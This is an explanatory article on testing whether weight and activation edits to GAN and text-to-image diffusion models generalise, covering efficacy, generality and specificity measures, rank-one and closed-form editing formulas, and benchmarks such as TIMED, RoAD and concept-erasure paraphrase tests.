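# Testing whether edits to generative image models generalise across their outputs

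## What does it mean for an edit to an image model to generalise?

A generative image model is a neural network that produces new pictures, usually from a written description. Its developers fit its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to a large collection of images. The trained model reproduces associations from those images that people may later want to change. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) reports that only 4% of the pictures Stable Diffusion produced from the prompt "A photo of a CEO" showed women. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to edit a trained model. An edit changes the weights, or the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing a picture), so that a chosen concept appears more, less or differently in the model's pictures.

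Published edits usually come with a few sample pictures in which the edit worked, which shows that it can work. Whether the edit generalises depends on how often it works across everything else the model can generate, and even stating this question precisely takes some care.

### Two kinds of image generator

For the purposes of a test, an image generator is a function $x = G_\theta(p, s)$ with weights $\theta$ that takes a random seed $s$ and, in most current systems, a prompt $p$, and returns an image $x$. The seed is the only source of randomness, so the same weights, prompt and seed produce the same image, apart from rounding differences between machines. A tester can therefore give the original and edited models the same prompt and seed to get paired samples, two images that differ only because of the edit.

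Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are the older design, and many of the early editing experiments used them. A GAN trains two networks against each other. A generator draws pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. After training, only the generator is needed to make pictures. It takes a latent code, a vector of random numbers fixed by the seed, and turns it into a picture in one pass through its layers. Each layer outputs a stack of coarse grids of activations, and Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) call each grid a unit in *GAN Dissection*. Some units track recognisable objects. In a GAN that draws dining rooms, they found a unit whose high activations lined up with the tables. The GANs in these experiments take no prompt, and each draws one type of picture, such as churches, bedrooms or faces.

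Diffusion models start from an image of random noise and remove the noise in many small steps, using the same network at each step. In a text-to-image diffusion model, a separate text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. The embeddings enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers, where one weight matrix turns each embedding into a key and another turns it into a value. The layer compares each location in the half-finished image with all the keys and gives it an average of the values, weighted towards the tokens that match it best. If the prompt contains "roses", for example, a region that is becoming a flower draws mainly on the value for that word. Because the two matrices act only on the text, they are a convenient place to change what a word looks like.

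### Retouching, steering and editing

Editing an image model changes what it generates for everyone who uses it afterwards. Painting over a fake watermark in a generated picture of a church changes only that picture. Rewording the prompt or adjusting the latent code can remove the watermark from one generation, but the next person to run the model will get watermarks at the same rate as before. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the weights of one layer of a church GAN so that the model stopped drawing watermarks. On his website, Bau (2020) compared his earlier painting tool to editing the fields of one database record, and the newer work to editing the logic of the program.

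The methods differ in what they alter. Fine-tuning continues the training, on new examples or towards a new objective, until the outputs shift. A direct weight update skips the training loop and solves for the new weights. For erasing a concept, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general form

$$\min_W \; \lVert W c_{\text{erase}} - W_0\, c_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

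where $W_0$ is a weight matrix in the original model, $W$ its replacement, $c_{\text{erase}}$ the embedding of the unwanted concept and $c_{\text{target}}$ the embedding of whatever should take its place. The new matrix responds to the unwanted phrase much as the old one responded to the substitute. Orgad and colleagues apply an update of this family to the cross-attention matrices; Arad and colleagues (2023), in *ReFACT*, apply theirs to the text encoder.

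Other edits change the model's activations and leave its weights alone. One such edit adds a multiple of a concept direction, a vector (usually learned from examples) along which the presence of a concept rises or falls. Another fixes a unit's activation at zero, which switches the unit off, or at some other value.

The line between steering and editing blurs when the intervention is on activations. Zeroing a unit for one picture is steering, but zeroing it on every run is indistinguishable from an edit to anyone who sees only the outputs. Researchers on concept erasure do distinguish the two. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026), for example, separates methods that modify parameters from "training-free" ones that intervene only during sampling. The distinction matters for deployment, since anyone who holds the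 weights can leave out a sampling-time step, but it doesn't affect how one counts successes among generated images.

### The quantity to estimate

What an edit is supposed to change is the prevalence of a concept, the share of sampled images in which it is present. Write $c(x) = 1$ if the scorer (a classifier, a vision-language model or a person) finds the concept in image $x$, and $c(x) = 0$ if not. Let $\theta_0$ be the original model, $\theta_1$ the edited one, and $D$ a distribution over prompts and seeds. The quantity to estimate is

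$$\Delta(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,s)\sim D}\big[\, c(G_{\theta_1}(p,s)) - c(G_{\theta_0}(p,s)) \,\big].$$

An edit that adds a concept should make $\Delta$ positive. A perfect erasure makes it equal to minus the original prevalence.

Bau and colleagues estimated a similar quantity in 2018. They forced a set of units on, then off, averaged the presence of an object over random latent codes and image locations in each case, and called the difference between the two averages the average causal effect. Unlike $\Delta$, this effect is measured against the model with the units switched off rather than the original model, and it is based on pixels rather than pictures. The second difference can be large. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), removing the 20 units most specific to trees from a church GAN cut tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 random images, and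 the trees that remained were fewer and smaller. Prevalence probably fell by less, since a picture still counts if only part of a tree remains.

The choice of $D$ is easy to leave out, but it determines whether an edit counts as generalising. In the 2018 experiments, Bau and colleagues also took 20 units that produce doors and switched them on at different places in church scenes. A door appeared on buildings, especially over a window or brickwork, in a size and style that suited the wall. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The edit therefore mostly generalises over locations on buildings but fails completely over the sky. Over all locations, the result depends on how much of a typical church picture is sky.

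The same thing in symbols: split the inputs into groups, let $w_k$ be the share of group $k$ in $D$ and $\Delta_k$ the change within it, and

$$\Delta(D) = \sum_k w_k \Delta_k .$$

The edit determines the $\Delta_k$, but whoever designs the test chooses the $w_k$. Suppose an edit adds its concept to every close-up and to no wide shot, in a model that never drew the concept before. A test set with 90% close-ups gives a change of 90 percentage points, and one with 10% gives a change of 10 points. Both results are correct, so the claim that an edit generalises is true or false only for a specified set of prompts and seeds.

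### Efficacy, generality and specificity

Most evaluations use three standard choices of $D$, which Orgad and colleagues took from work on language models. Efficacy is how often the edit works on the prompt used to make it. Generality is how often it works on related prompts that were not used to make it. Specificity is how often inputs that should be unaffected stay unaffected. If the edit makes the prompt "A dog" produce a green dog, then "A dog" with fresh seeds measures efficacy, "A puppy" and "A chihuahua" measure generality, and "A cat" and "A wolf", which should keep their usual colours, measure specificity.

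In a language model these are cheap to compute. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) defines generality, there under the name generalisation, as

$$\mathbb{E}_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \in N(x_i)} \big[\, P(o_i \mid \tilde{x}) > P(o_i^c \mid \tilde{x}) \,\big],$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt of edit $i$, $N(x_i)$ a set of paraphrases, $o_i$ the new answer and $o_i^c$ the old one. The inequality counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't. For specificity the prompts concern neighbouring subjects and the inequality flips, because there the old answer should still win. The edited model supplies both probabilities directly. A text-to-image model supplies no such probability for "the roses are blue", so the tester has to draw pictures and judge them. Orgad and colleagues drew 24 per prompt, each with a different seed,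 and used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, to classify each as closer to the old description or the new one.

Specificity is the hardest of the three to test, because nearly all inputs should be unaffected by an edit and most are in no danger of changing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found that edits tended to damage facts about similar subjects, and that tests on randomly chosen unrelated facts barely detected this. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two of the methods they compared also led the model to describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist. One fine-tuned model had perfect efficacy but got nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects wrong.

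Generality also trades off against specificity. Orgad and colleagues' method has an adjustable penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. In one of their examples, an edit meant to put cows on a beach also puts goats there when the penalty is weak, but fails to change paintings of cows when it is strong. A generality score therefore means little without a specificity score, since an edit that put everything on a beach would get full marks for generality.

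The goals for erasure are similar but stricter. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) requires that no prompt containing the concept's words yield identifiable evidence of it. It also requires that the output distribution stay close to the original for prompts about similar concepts, and that quality and diversity be indistinguishable from before for unrelated prompts. The first requirement applies to every prompt containing the concept's words, so an average over a sample can refute it but never confirm it. It also leaves out prompts that describe the concept without using its words, which someone trying to get around the erasure would presumably try early.

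Even with the right prompts, a single number per measure doesn't show whether failures are spread across seeds or concentrated in certain prompts. A generality of 80% could mean that every related prompt works on four seeds out of five, or that four prompts in five always work and the fifth never does. In the first case, a user who gets a bad picture can try again with another seed, but in the second, trying again won't help a user whose prompt always fails.

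In 1,000 pictures from the unedited church GAN, Bau and colleagues found 64 watermarks in the middle of the image and 26 at the bottom. Switching off 30 units related to text left none in the middle and 6 at the bottom. This is a 93% reduction overall, but only 77% at the bottom. Anyone who had looked only at pictures with central watermarks would have concluded that the edit removed every watermark.

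Averages can also hide overcorrection. Orgad and colleagues tried to even out the share of men and women that Stable Diffusion draws for various professions, and the average distance from an equal split fell by about half. But teachers went from 85% women to 35%, and lawyers from 29% to 62%. Both changes count as improvements because the shares ended up closer to 50%, even though most of the teachers are now men and most of the lawyers are women.

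### The bedroom lamps

*Turning off lights with model editing* (Marks, 2023), a LessWrong post, retells a favourite example of a model edit from David Bau, who worked on several of these experiments. Bau's group wanted a picture of an ordinary bedroom with the lamps switched off, and could not get one by prompting. (Marks tried three prompts on the text-to-image model DALL-E 2 and got one borderline success, in which the whole room was dark.) So the group took a GAN that generates images of bedrooms, found a unit that seemed to control the brightness of the lamps, and dimmed them by setting the unit to the level they wanted.

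According to Marks, dimming the lamps did not change the light reflected off the walls, and the researchers found about 20 other units for subtler lighting effects. When a room had two lamps, both dimmed together, and the researchers found no unit that would change only one.

The story needs some caution as evidence because it comes from Bau's talks, and Marks confirmed in a comment that the paper his post links to does not contain it. That paper appears to be *Local Relighting of Real Scenes* (Cui, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022), which Bau co-authored and which describes a very similar edit. They marked the lit pixels in one generated bedroom, picked the channel that influenced those pixels most, and made pairs of pictures from the same latent code with only that channel changed. Brightening looked realistic, but dimming often left an unnatural dark patch over the lamp. They also avoided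 the two-lamp problem by changing the channel only in the region around one lamp, which left the other lamp's brightness unchanged. So the limit in Bau's story seems to come from setting a unit across the whole picture, since the network can draw one lamp brighter without the other.

The GAN takes no prompts, so $D$ for the lamp edit is a distribution over latent codes, and the natural choice is a large random sample of bedrooms. That sample will include rooms with no lamp, rooms lit mostly by daylight, and rooms with several lamps, though perhaps too few of the last to say much about them unless the tester looks for more. The test also has to cover the unit's range of settings, including the dim end, where the similar edit left dark patches. The tester also needs to define the concept being scored. If the wall glow persists as Marks describes, the edit could score very well on "the lamp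 is off" and badly on "the room looks as it would with the lamp off". A scorer that looks only for lit lamps would also pass a picture in which the lamp had vanished or turned into a black smudge. The result would hold only for bedrooms, because this GAN generates nothing else.

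## Why would an edit made from a few examples reach the rest of the outputs?

A unit that dims the lamps in one bedroom can dim them in others if the network uses the same unit wherever it draws a lamp. Weight edits rely on the same kind of reuse. If a model uses one piece of computation for all church domes, changing that piece to alter one dome also alters the rest, including domes in images not yet generated. How much models reuse computation this way has to be tested, and it seems to differ a lot between concepts.

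### A layer as a memory

Bau and colleagues brought the idea to image generation in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, where they treated one layer of a GAN as a memory that maps keys to values. A key $k$ is the list of activations entering the layer at one location in the picture. The value $v$ is the small patch of activations the layer outputs for that key, which later layers turn into a shape. In a typical layer, the key has 512 numbers and the value has 2,304. Multiplying the key by the layer's weight matrix $W$ retrieves the value, so $v \approx Wk$.

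If all the keys had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, the matrix $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ would return every value exactly, because the dot product of any two different keys is zero. But a layer with 512 inputs can have at most 512 such keys. With more keys than that, the weights can only be a best fit, and changing one stored pair disturbs others.

To make an edit, the user copies part of one generated picture, such as a hat, and pastes it into another, such as onto a horse's head. The activations at the horse's head give the key $k_*$ and those of the hat give the new value $v_*$. The method then looks for weights that return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise fit the old pairs as well as possible:

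$$\min_W \lVert V - WK \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W k_* = v_* ,$$

where the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the existing keys and values. With $C = KK^\top$ and original weights $W_0$, the solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + u\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

for some vector $u$. The added term is a column times a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Solving for $u$ gives the change in the layer's output at any other key $k$:

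$$(W_1 - W_0)\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W_0 k_*).$$

Every location gets the same change, scaled by how well its key matches $k_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which keys vary a lot, so a match in an unusual direction counts for more. Bau and colleagues found that a given key tends to match similar places in different pictures, which is why adding a hat to one horse can add hats to others. In practice the user also selects a few more horse heads, and the method computes the row vector from all of them.

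They claimed that "every single change affects a whole category of images". Their tests on 10,000 generated pictures partly support this. An edit that replaced domes with spires, using ten directions rather than one, correctly changed 92% of dome pixels. Fine-tuning all the weights for the same change correctly changed 41%, and altered far more of the picture outside the domes. They attribute this to overfitting, because when every weight is free to move, the generator can reproduce the edited examples without changing how it draws anything else. However, replacing domes with trees changed only 49% of dome pixels, and an edit to add smiles to a face GAN raised the share of smiling faces from 78% to 84%. The before-and-after pictures in their appendix also make the method look more effective than it usually is, because they are the twelve out of 1,000 for each edit that score highest along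 the edit's direction, and the formula predicts the largest change in those pictures.

Restricting which weights can change helps prevent overfitting, but the variety of the training examples seems to matter at least as much. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) asked users to warp a handful of generated pictures, for instance by stretching a cat's ears. A model trained on those pictures alone reproduced them but did not apply the warp to new cats. Wang and colleagues then redrew each example in many random colours and textures while keeping its shape, so that the same warp still applied. With these added, 5 to 10 warped pictures were enough for the edit to generalise, and tuning one layer worked about as well as tuning all of them.

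### The same idea in a text-to-image model

Orgad and colleagues' method, Text-to-Image Model Editing (TIME), changes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. (In the GAN terms used above, the embedding would be the key, and the outputs of both matrices would be values.) The user supplies a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder mixes information between words, so the embedding of "roses" in the second prompt already contains some information about the colour blue. TIME pairs each source embedding $c_i$ with the embedding $c_i^*$ of the same token in the destination prompt, and discards the embedding of "blue".

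For each matrix $W$, TIME chooses the replacement $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W' c_i - W c_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term pulls the source prompt towards the destination. The second adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, and the penalty $\lambda$ sets how much they count. Setting the derivative to zero gives a single solution:

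$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i W c_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The calculation needs no training or images, and takes about 0.4 seconds in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 16 cross-attention layers. The drawback is that TIME has no equivalent of $C$, the record of which keys the model uses. It therefore penalises change equally in every direction of the embedding space, whether or not any real word lies there.

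### One token, worked through

Suppose the edit involves a single token whose embedding $c$ has length 1. Write $\delta = Wc^* - Wc$ for the intended change and $\Delta W = W' - W$ for the update. The solution above then rearranges to

$$\Delta W\,(\lambda I + cc^\top) = \delta c^\top .$$

Because $c^\top c = 1$, multiplying $c^\top$ by the bracket just gives $(1+\lambda)\,c^\top$. Therefore

$$\Delta W = \frac{\delta c^\top}{1+\lambda}.$$

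Now take any other embedding $x$ of length 1, and let $s = c^\top x$ be its cosine similarity to the source. Its output moves by

$$\Delta W x = \frac{s}{1+\lambda}\,\delta .$$

The source itself has $s = 1$ and moves by $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the intended change.

| Embedding | Shift at λ = 0.1 | Shift at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source (s = 1) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Close to the source (s = 0.8) | 0.73 | 0.40 |
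| Further away (s = 0.3) | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The formula depends on the other word only through $s$. If "puppy" and "wolf" both had a similarity of 0.8 to "dog", an edit that makes dogs green would push both of them 73% of the way, even though the change is generality for the puppy and unwanted for the wolf.

Raising $\lambda$ shrinks all the shifts by the same factor, so it can move words below a threshold but can't change which words shift more. Suppose the animal turns green once the shift passes one half. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this happens for every word with $s$ above 0.55, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ for every word with $s$ above 0.75. If $s$ is 0.8 for "puppy" and 0.6 for "wolf", both animals turn green at the lower penalty, but only the puppy does at the higher one. If the values are swapped, no value of $\lambda$ will turn the puppy green without also turning the wolf green.

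Orgad and colleagues saw this kind of spillover when they tried to balance the genders shown for each profession. Editing "developer" to produce more women also produced more female CEOs, and professions with the same stereotypical gender tended to affect each other more. They had to search for a separate $\lambda$ for each profession, and the values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks.

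The worked example is useful for seeing which words an edit will reach, but not for choosing $\lambda$. By the one-token formula, $\lambda = 100$ should leave about 1% of the intended change. But in Orgad and colleagues' trials on eight validation edits, generality was 67.8% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 62.5% at $\lambda = 100$, and it took a penalty of 100,000 to bring it down to 33%. Part of the reason is probably that real embeddings are much longer than 1. For an embedding of length $L$, the source moves by a fraction $L^2/(L^2+\lambda)$ of the intended change, so a penalty of 100 does little if $L^2$ is in the thousands. TIME also edits every token at once, in four wordings of the prompt and in both matrices of all 16 layers. And generality is measured by counting pictures, not by the shift in a layer's output.

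An obvious way to limit the spillover is to list the words that should not change. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a later method of the same family, adds a term $\lVert W'c_j - Wc_j \rVert_2^2$ for each listed concept $c_j$. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove that this reduces the spillover but doesn't eliminate it. A least-squares solution balances errors against each other, so a listed concept still moves in proportion to its overlap with the edited one (measured, as in the GAN case, after discounting common directions). Their own method requires $\Delta W c_j = 0$ for every listed concept, but the model still got slightly worse at most of the concepts it was supposed to keep. They attribute this to the position information that the text encoder adds to each embedding, which makes the vectors the layer receives slightly different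 from those on the list. The guarantee also doesn't cover unlisted words.

### Why an edit can stay narrow

The formula predicts good generality only if words for the same thing have similar embeddings, and often they don't. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) reports distances in the embedding space of CLIP, which supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. "Dog" was 0.419 from "cat" and 0.466 from "pig", but 0.539 from "guide dog". If these are distances between vectors of length 1, the similarities to "dog" are 0.91 for "cat" and 0.85 for "guide dog". With $\lambda = 0.1$, an edit to "dog" would then move cats by 0.83 and guide dogs by 0.78. The true figure for guide dogs may be higher, since cross-attention reads each token separately and "guide dog" contains the token "dog". A test of such an edit should find that it changed some cats and missed some dogs.

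Xue and colleagues found that erasing an object from an image model can miss some of its synonyms and sub-types, or suppress neighbouring concepts as well. They used a vision-language model to check what the pictures still showed. After an edit with ESD, which fine-tunes the model to steer away from a concept, the erased object was recognisable in only 3% of pictures, but synonyms and sub-types still appeared in 40%, down from 92% before the edit. UCE, another erasure method, cut synonyms and sub-types to 8%, but it also cut neighbouring concepts that should have survived from 81% to 15%.

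They also compared two ways of choosing extra terms to erase alongside the target, using the same training objective. One sampled random points from a sphere around the target in CLIP's embedding space, and the other used a list of related terms from a language model. On related terms that neither version had trained on, the object was still recognisable in 62% of pictures with sphere sampling and 26% with the list. This is good evidence that closeness in the embedding space is a poor way to judge which words belong to a concept, although the list method is their own proposal.

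Ordinary synonyms such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck" may be less of a problem for erasure. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), UCE and ESD still erased strongly when the prompt used a synonym, but they damaged outputs for synonyms of the concepts they were meant to keep. The unedited model produced a recognisable object for 58.5% of synonym prompts, compared with 78% for the original names. A tester who skips this baseline will blame the edit for some failures that were already there.

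#### More than one route to the same concept

A model can also draw the same thing by several internal routes, and the edit may block only some of them. This can happen simply because the concept's name has more than one word. UCE edits only the last token of a phrase, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason Stable Diffusion still draws golf balls and cassette players after the edit. Presumably "golf" still produces a golf ball even after "ball" has lost its usual meaning. If so, the edit should fail most often on concepts that the first word is enough to identify.

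In the church GAN, switching off 30 units left 6 watermarks, all at the bottom of the picture. Bau and colleagues then switched off 60 units, which still left 4 and began to distort the churches. A rank-one change to the weights left none. Apparently the central and bottom watermarks relied on partly different units but shared a direction, so the number of routes one finds depends on whether one looks for units or directions.

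Their edit to remove glasses from faces, which used three directions, was less complete. It removed most of the glasses but left the side arms on some faces, along with the distortion the lenses had caused. Testing an edit like this will produce images with leftover fragments as well as complete failures, and the success rate will depend on whether the scorer counts a stray side arm as glasses.

#### What happens after the edited layer

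The formulas above describe the output of one matrix, but many non-linear steps separate that output from the picture. Even within a single GAN layer, normalisation and cut-offs follow the matrix multiplication, so Bau and colleagues could not solve for the new weights directly. They kept the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ from the linear case and searched numerically for how far to move along it. In a diffusion model, the edited keys and values pass through the attention weighting and all the later layers at every denoising step. A shift of 0.73 may therefore make a dog fully green or leave it brown; it does not make the dog 73% green. If that is right, results on related prompts should cluster near complete success and complete failure, with fewer in between than the smooth formula suggests.

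Zhang and colleagues' results on FLUX, a newer type of image generator, look similar. UCE erased five of ten objects completely, but churches were still recognisable in 63% of pictures and gas pumps in 73%. In Stable Diffusion, UCE had reduced these figures to 4% and 6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a linear update may not capture the geometry of the newer model. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own update is also linear and reduced the figures in FLUX to 12% for churches and zero for gas pumps.

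Some failures come from the limits of the unedited model rather than from how the edit spreads. TIME cannot teach a model to draw something new, and Orgad and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between how well an edit worked and how well the unedited model drew the destination prompt. If the unedited model can't draw "a green chihuahua", the edit will probably fail on "a chihuahua" too, however close the word is to "dog". Running the explicit prompts through the unedited model first will identify these cases.

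#### Concepts with several visual forms

Broad concepts are harder still, because there may be no single thing to edit. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits violence into bloodshed, gunfights and riots. In its sample pictures, two existing erasure methods, Safree and TRCE, mostly suppressed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots in place.

The one-token formula gives a rough idea of why. Suppose the three forms had embeddings at right angles to each other, and an edit used their average direction. That direction would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ to each form, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ each would move by only 0.52 of the intended change. With sixteen forms, the similarity falls to 0.25 and the shift to 0.23. The embeddings of real forms of violence surely overlap more than this, but an edit built from the word "violence"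 or from a few bloody examples won't be equally similar to all of them, and will have more effect on the forms it most resembles.

Cai and colleagues therefore use several directions for one concept. They write prompts that contain the concept, remove it from a copy of each prompt, and generate pictures from both with the same seed. They cluster the differences between the paired pictures' CLIP embeddings and treat the centre of each cluster as one form of the concept. During generation, they steer the model away from whichever form best matches the prompt. They use 16 forms for broad concepts such as violence, two for a cartoon character and one for an artist's style. For sexual and shocking content, using 16 forms instead of one erased the content more completely, but the pictures matched their prompts somewhat less well.

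Their overall scores barely show the problem that their sample pictures illustrate. On a standard set of violence prompts, an automatic detector flagged 40.1% of the original model's pictures as inappropriate. TRCE reduced this to 6.2%, and their own method to 5.8%. Either the gunfights and riots that TRCE leaves behind are rare in those prompts, or the detector doesn't flag them, or the sample pictures are unrepresentative. A single figure for "violence" isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. That would take separate prompts and counts for each form of violence, including forms that the people who made the edit did not have in mind.

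## Which inputs should the test cover?

People who make an edit usually try it on the prompts they had in mind, and those are the prompts on which it is most likely to work. A test set has to reach further. One way to build it is to start at the edit and move outwards in steps, shown here for the edit that makes "A dog" produce a green dog:

| Inputs | Example | What the edited model should draw |
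|---|---|---|
| The same prompt with new seeds | "A dog" | A green dog |
| A paraphrase | "A pet that barks" | A green dog |
| A synonym or sub-type | "A puppy", "A chihuahua" | A green puppy or chihuahua |
| A composition | "A dog on a red sofa" | A green dog, with the sofa still red |
| A near neighbour | "A wolf", "A cat" | The animal in its usual colours |
| An unrelated prompt | "A bus in the rain" | What the original model would draw |

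The top row tests efficacy, the bottom two test specificity, and the rest test generality. Testing an erasure takes the same steps, except that the concept should be missing instead of green. The tester has to decide what belongs in each row before looking at any pictures. Someone who wants every canine to be green would count the wolf as a sub-type, so a green wolf would be a success.

### The green dog and the TIMED protocol

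Orgad and colleagues built a dataset called TIMED to test TIME, and later work has reused both the data and the procedure. Each of TIMED's 147 entries contains a source and a destination prompt for making the edit, five positive prompts whose images the edit should change, and five negative prompts whose images it should leave alone. In the entry for making dogs green, the positives are "A puppy", "An angry dog", "A bulldog", "A chihuahua" and "A pixel art of a dog". The negatives are "A cat", "A bunny", "A hyena", "A fox" and "A wolf". Every test prompt has a destination version, such as "A green puppy", so that CLIP can measure which of the two descriptions better matches the generated image.

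With 24 seeds per prompt, one entry produces 24 pictures for efficacy, 120 for generality and 120 for specificity. Orgad and colleagues report these averages over the 104 entries they kept:

| | Baseline | TIME | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.50% | 88.10% | 98.08% |
| Generality | 12.33% | 69.04% | 94.72% |
| Specificity | 90.13% | 68.34% | 90.13% |

The baseline is the unedited model with the ordinary prompts. The oracle is also the unedited model, but when testing efficacy and generality it receives the explicit request, such as "A green puppy". When testing specificity it receives the ordinary negative prompts, so its specificity score equals the baseline's.

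CLIP misclassified about 10% of the unedited model's pictures of neighbouring concepts, and the edit lowered specificity by about another 22 points, to 68.34%. Without the baseline, the edit would appear to have spoiled almost a third of the pictures. The baseline matters for generality too, since 12% of the positives counted as successes before the edit.

Comparing with the baseline also makes the result less dependent on the scorer. *ReFACT* reports new scores for TIME on the same dataset, with 25 seeds and a larger CLIP model. Efficacy and generality were about 5 points lower than in the original test, at 83.23% and 64.08%. Specificity was nearly 8 points higher, at 75.95%. The baselines also shifted in these directions, so the changes due to the edit differed much less between the two tests. Efficacy rose by 78 points in the original test and 79 in the new one, generality rose by 57 and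 58, and specificity fell by 22 and 20.

The oracle shows how much of a shortfall comes from the unedited model's own limits. Orgad and colleagues also used it to filter the dataset. They gave the unedited model the destination versions of the positives and dropped the 43 of 147 entries for which CLIP recognised fewer than 80% of the pictures.

The filter is reasonable for comparing methods, but the resulting scores overstate how well the methods work in practice. The scores cover only changes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could already draw well, so someone who picks an edit without checking this should expect worse results. The filter also has to be rerun for each model. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) tested edits to the larger Stable Diffusion XL on the 104 entries that had passed for version 1.4, although the newer model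 can probably draw some of the 43 that were excluded.

*ReFACT* adds its own dataset, RoAD, which has 100 entries about who holds a role or what something looks like and keeps the five positives and five negatives. One edit changes "The Prince of Wales" from Prince Charles to Prince William. Its positives include "Heir apparent to the British throne", which describes the role without using the title. Its negatives include "Prince Charles", because the edit should change who holds the title, not what Charles looks like. A negative prompt for the old answer is worth copying, because without it an edit could score well even if it turned every picture of Charles into William.

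A specificity score depends heavily on which edits and neighbours the dataset contains. The same editing method, ReFACT, had a specificity of 95.44% on RoAD but only 79.18% on TIMED. These scores were about 4 and 16 points below the baselines, respectively.

### Keeping the edit's own prompts out

A prompt that helped to make an edit can only measure efficacy. Testers can easily reuse such a prompt by mistake, because many methods use more prompts than the main one. For the green dog, TIME also fits its weights to "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of" the dog. All three would look like fair paraphrases to a tester who hadn't read the appendix. Seeds also measure only efficacy if they produced the pictures used to make the edit, as in Bau and colleagues' work with GANs.

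The test also has to exclude prompts used to choose settings. Orgad and colleagues tuned TIME on eight entries that were not among the 147. In their work on professions, they searched for a penalty λ that would bring the share of women to 45–55% on the prompt "A photo of a nurse". On five other prompts, including "A nurse laughing" and "A painting of a nurse", 92% of the people were still women after the edit, compared with 100% before. For construction workers, the share rose from 1.6% to 11.2%. The search may have failed for these two professions, but it is at least as likely that a balance found on one prompt didn't carry over to the others. Wording alone makes a large difference to the share of women, which was 36% for "A painting of a baker" and 76% for "a baker in the workplace".

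### The same concept in other words

Whether a test prompt contains the edited word can alone determine the result. EMBEDIT, the method He and colleagues propose, changes only the embedding of one word at the input to the text encoder. If a prompt doesn't contain that word, the model computes exactly what it did before the edit. Editing "dog" to produce green dogs therefore can't harm the output for "A wolf", but it also can't turn "A puppy" green.

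Even so, EMBEDIT scored 77.86% for generality on Stable Diffusion XL, against 51.43% for TIME. EMBEDIT doesn't change the images for positives that lack the edited word, so a score that high implies that most positives in TIMED contain it. In the paper's sample entry, which turns bears into polar bears, all five positives contain "bear", including "a bear on beach", "cubist bear" and "little bear". The generality score in TIMED therefore largely measures whether an edit holds when the same word appears in a new setting. Anyone who cares about synonyms should report separate scores for positives with and without the word. They should split the negatives the same way, because for a method like EMBEDIT the informative ones are prompts where the word has another meaning, such as "a hot dog".

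Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, ran a more direct test of rewording. They erased each of ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, birds and cats, using several methods, and prompted the models in two ways. The simple prompts had the form "A photo of" plus the class name. For the paraphrases they used sentences from ChatGPT, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies". An object detector then checked whether the erased object was in the picture. Some of the averages were:

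| Model | Still present, simple prompt | Still present, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.1% | 87.2% |
| AC | 3.3% | 47.6% |
| ESD-u | 12.5% | 39.4% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 28.2% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 13.8% |
| Receler | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Semantic Surgery | 1.5% | 2.0% |

AC, which fine-tunes the model to draw a substitute for the erased concept, looks almost as good as UCE on the simple prompts but much worse on the paraphrases. In the extreme case of birds, the detector found none in the pictures AC's model drew from the simple prompt, but found them in 82% of those it drew from paraphrases. If the test had used only the simple prompt, the erasure would have seemed perfect.

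The method that did best is Xiong and colleagues' own, so its lead needs independent confirmation. It plausibly did better because it doesn't require the prompt to use any particular word. It estimates from the embedding of the entire prompt whether the concept is present, then subtracts the concept's direction from all of the prompt's token embeddings.

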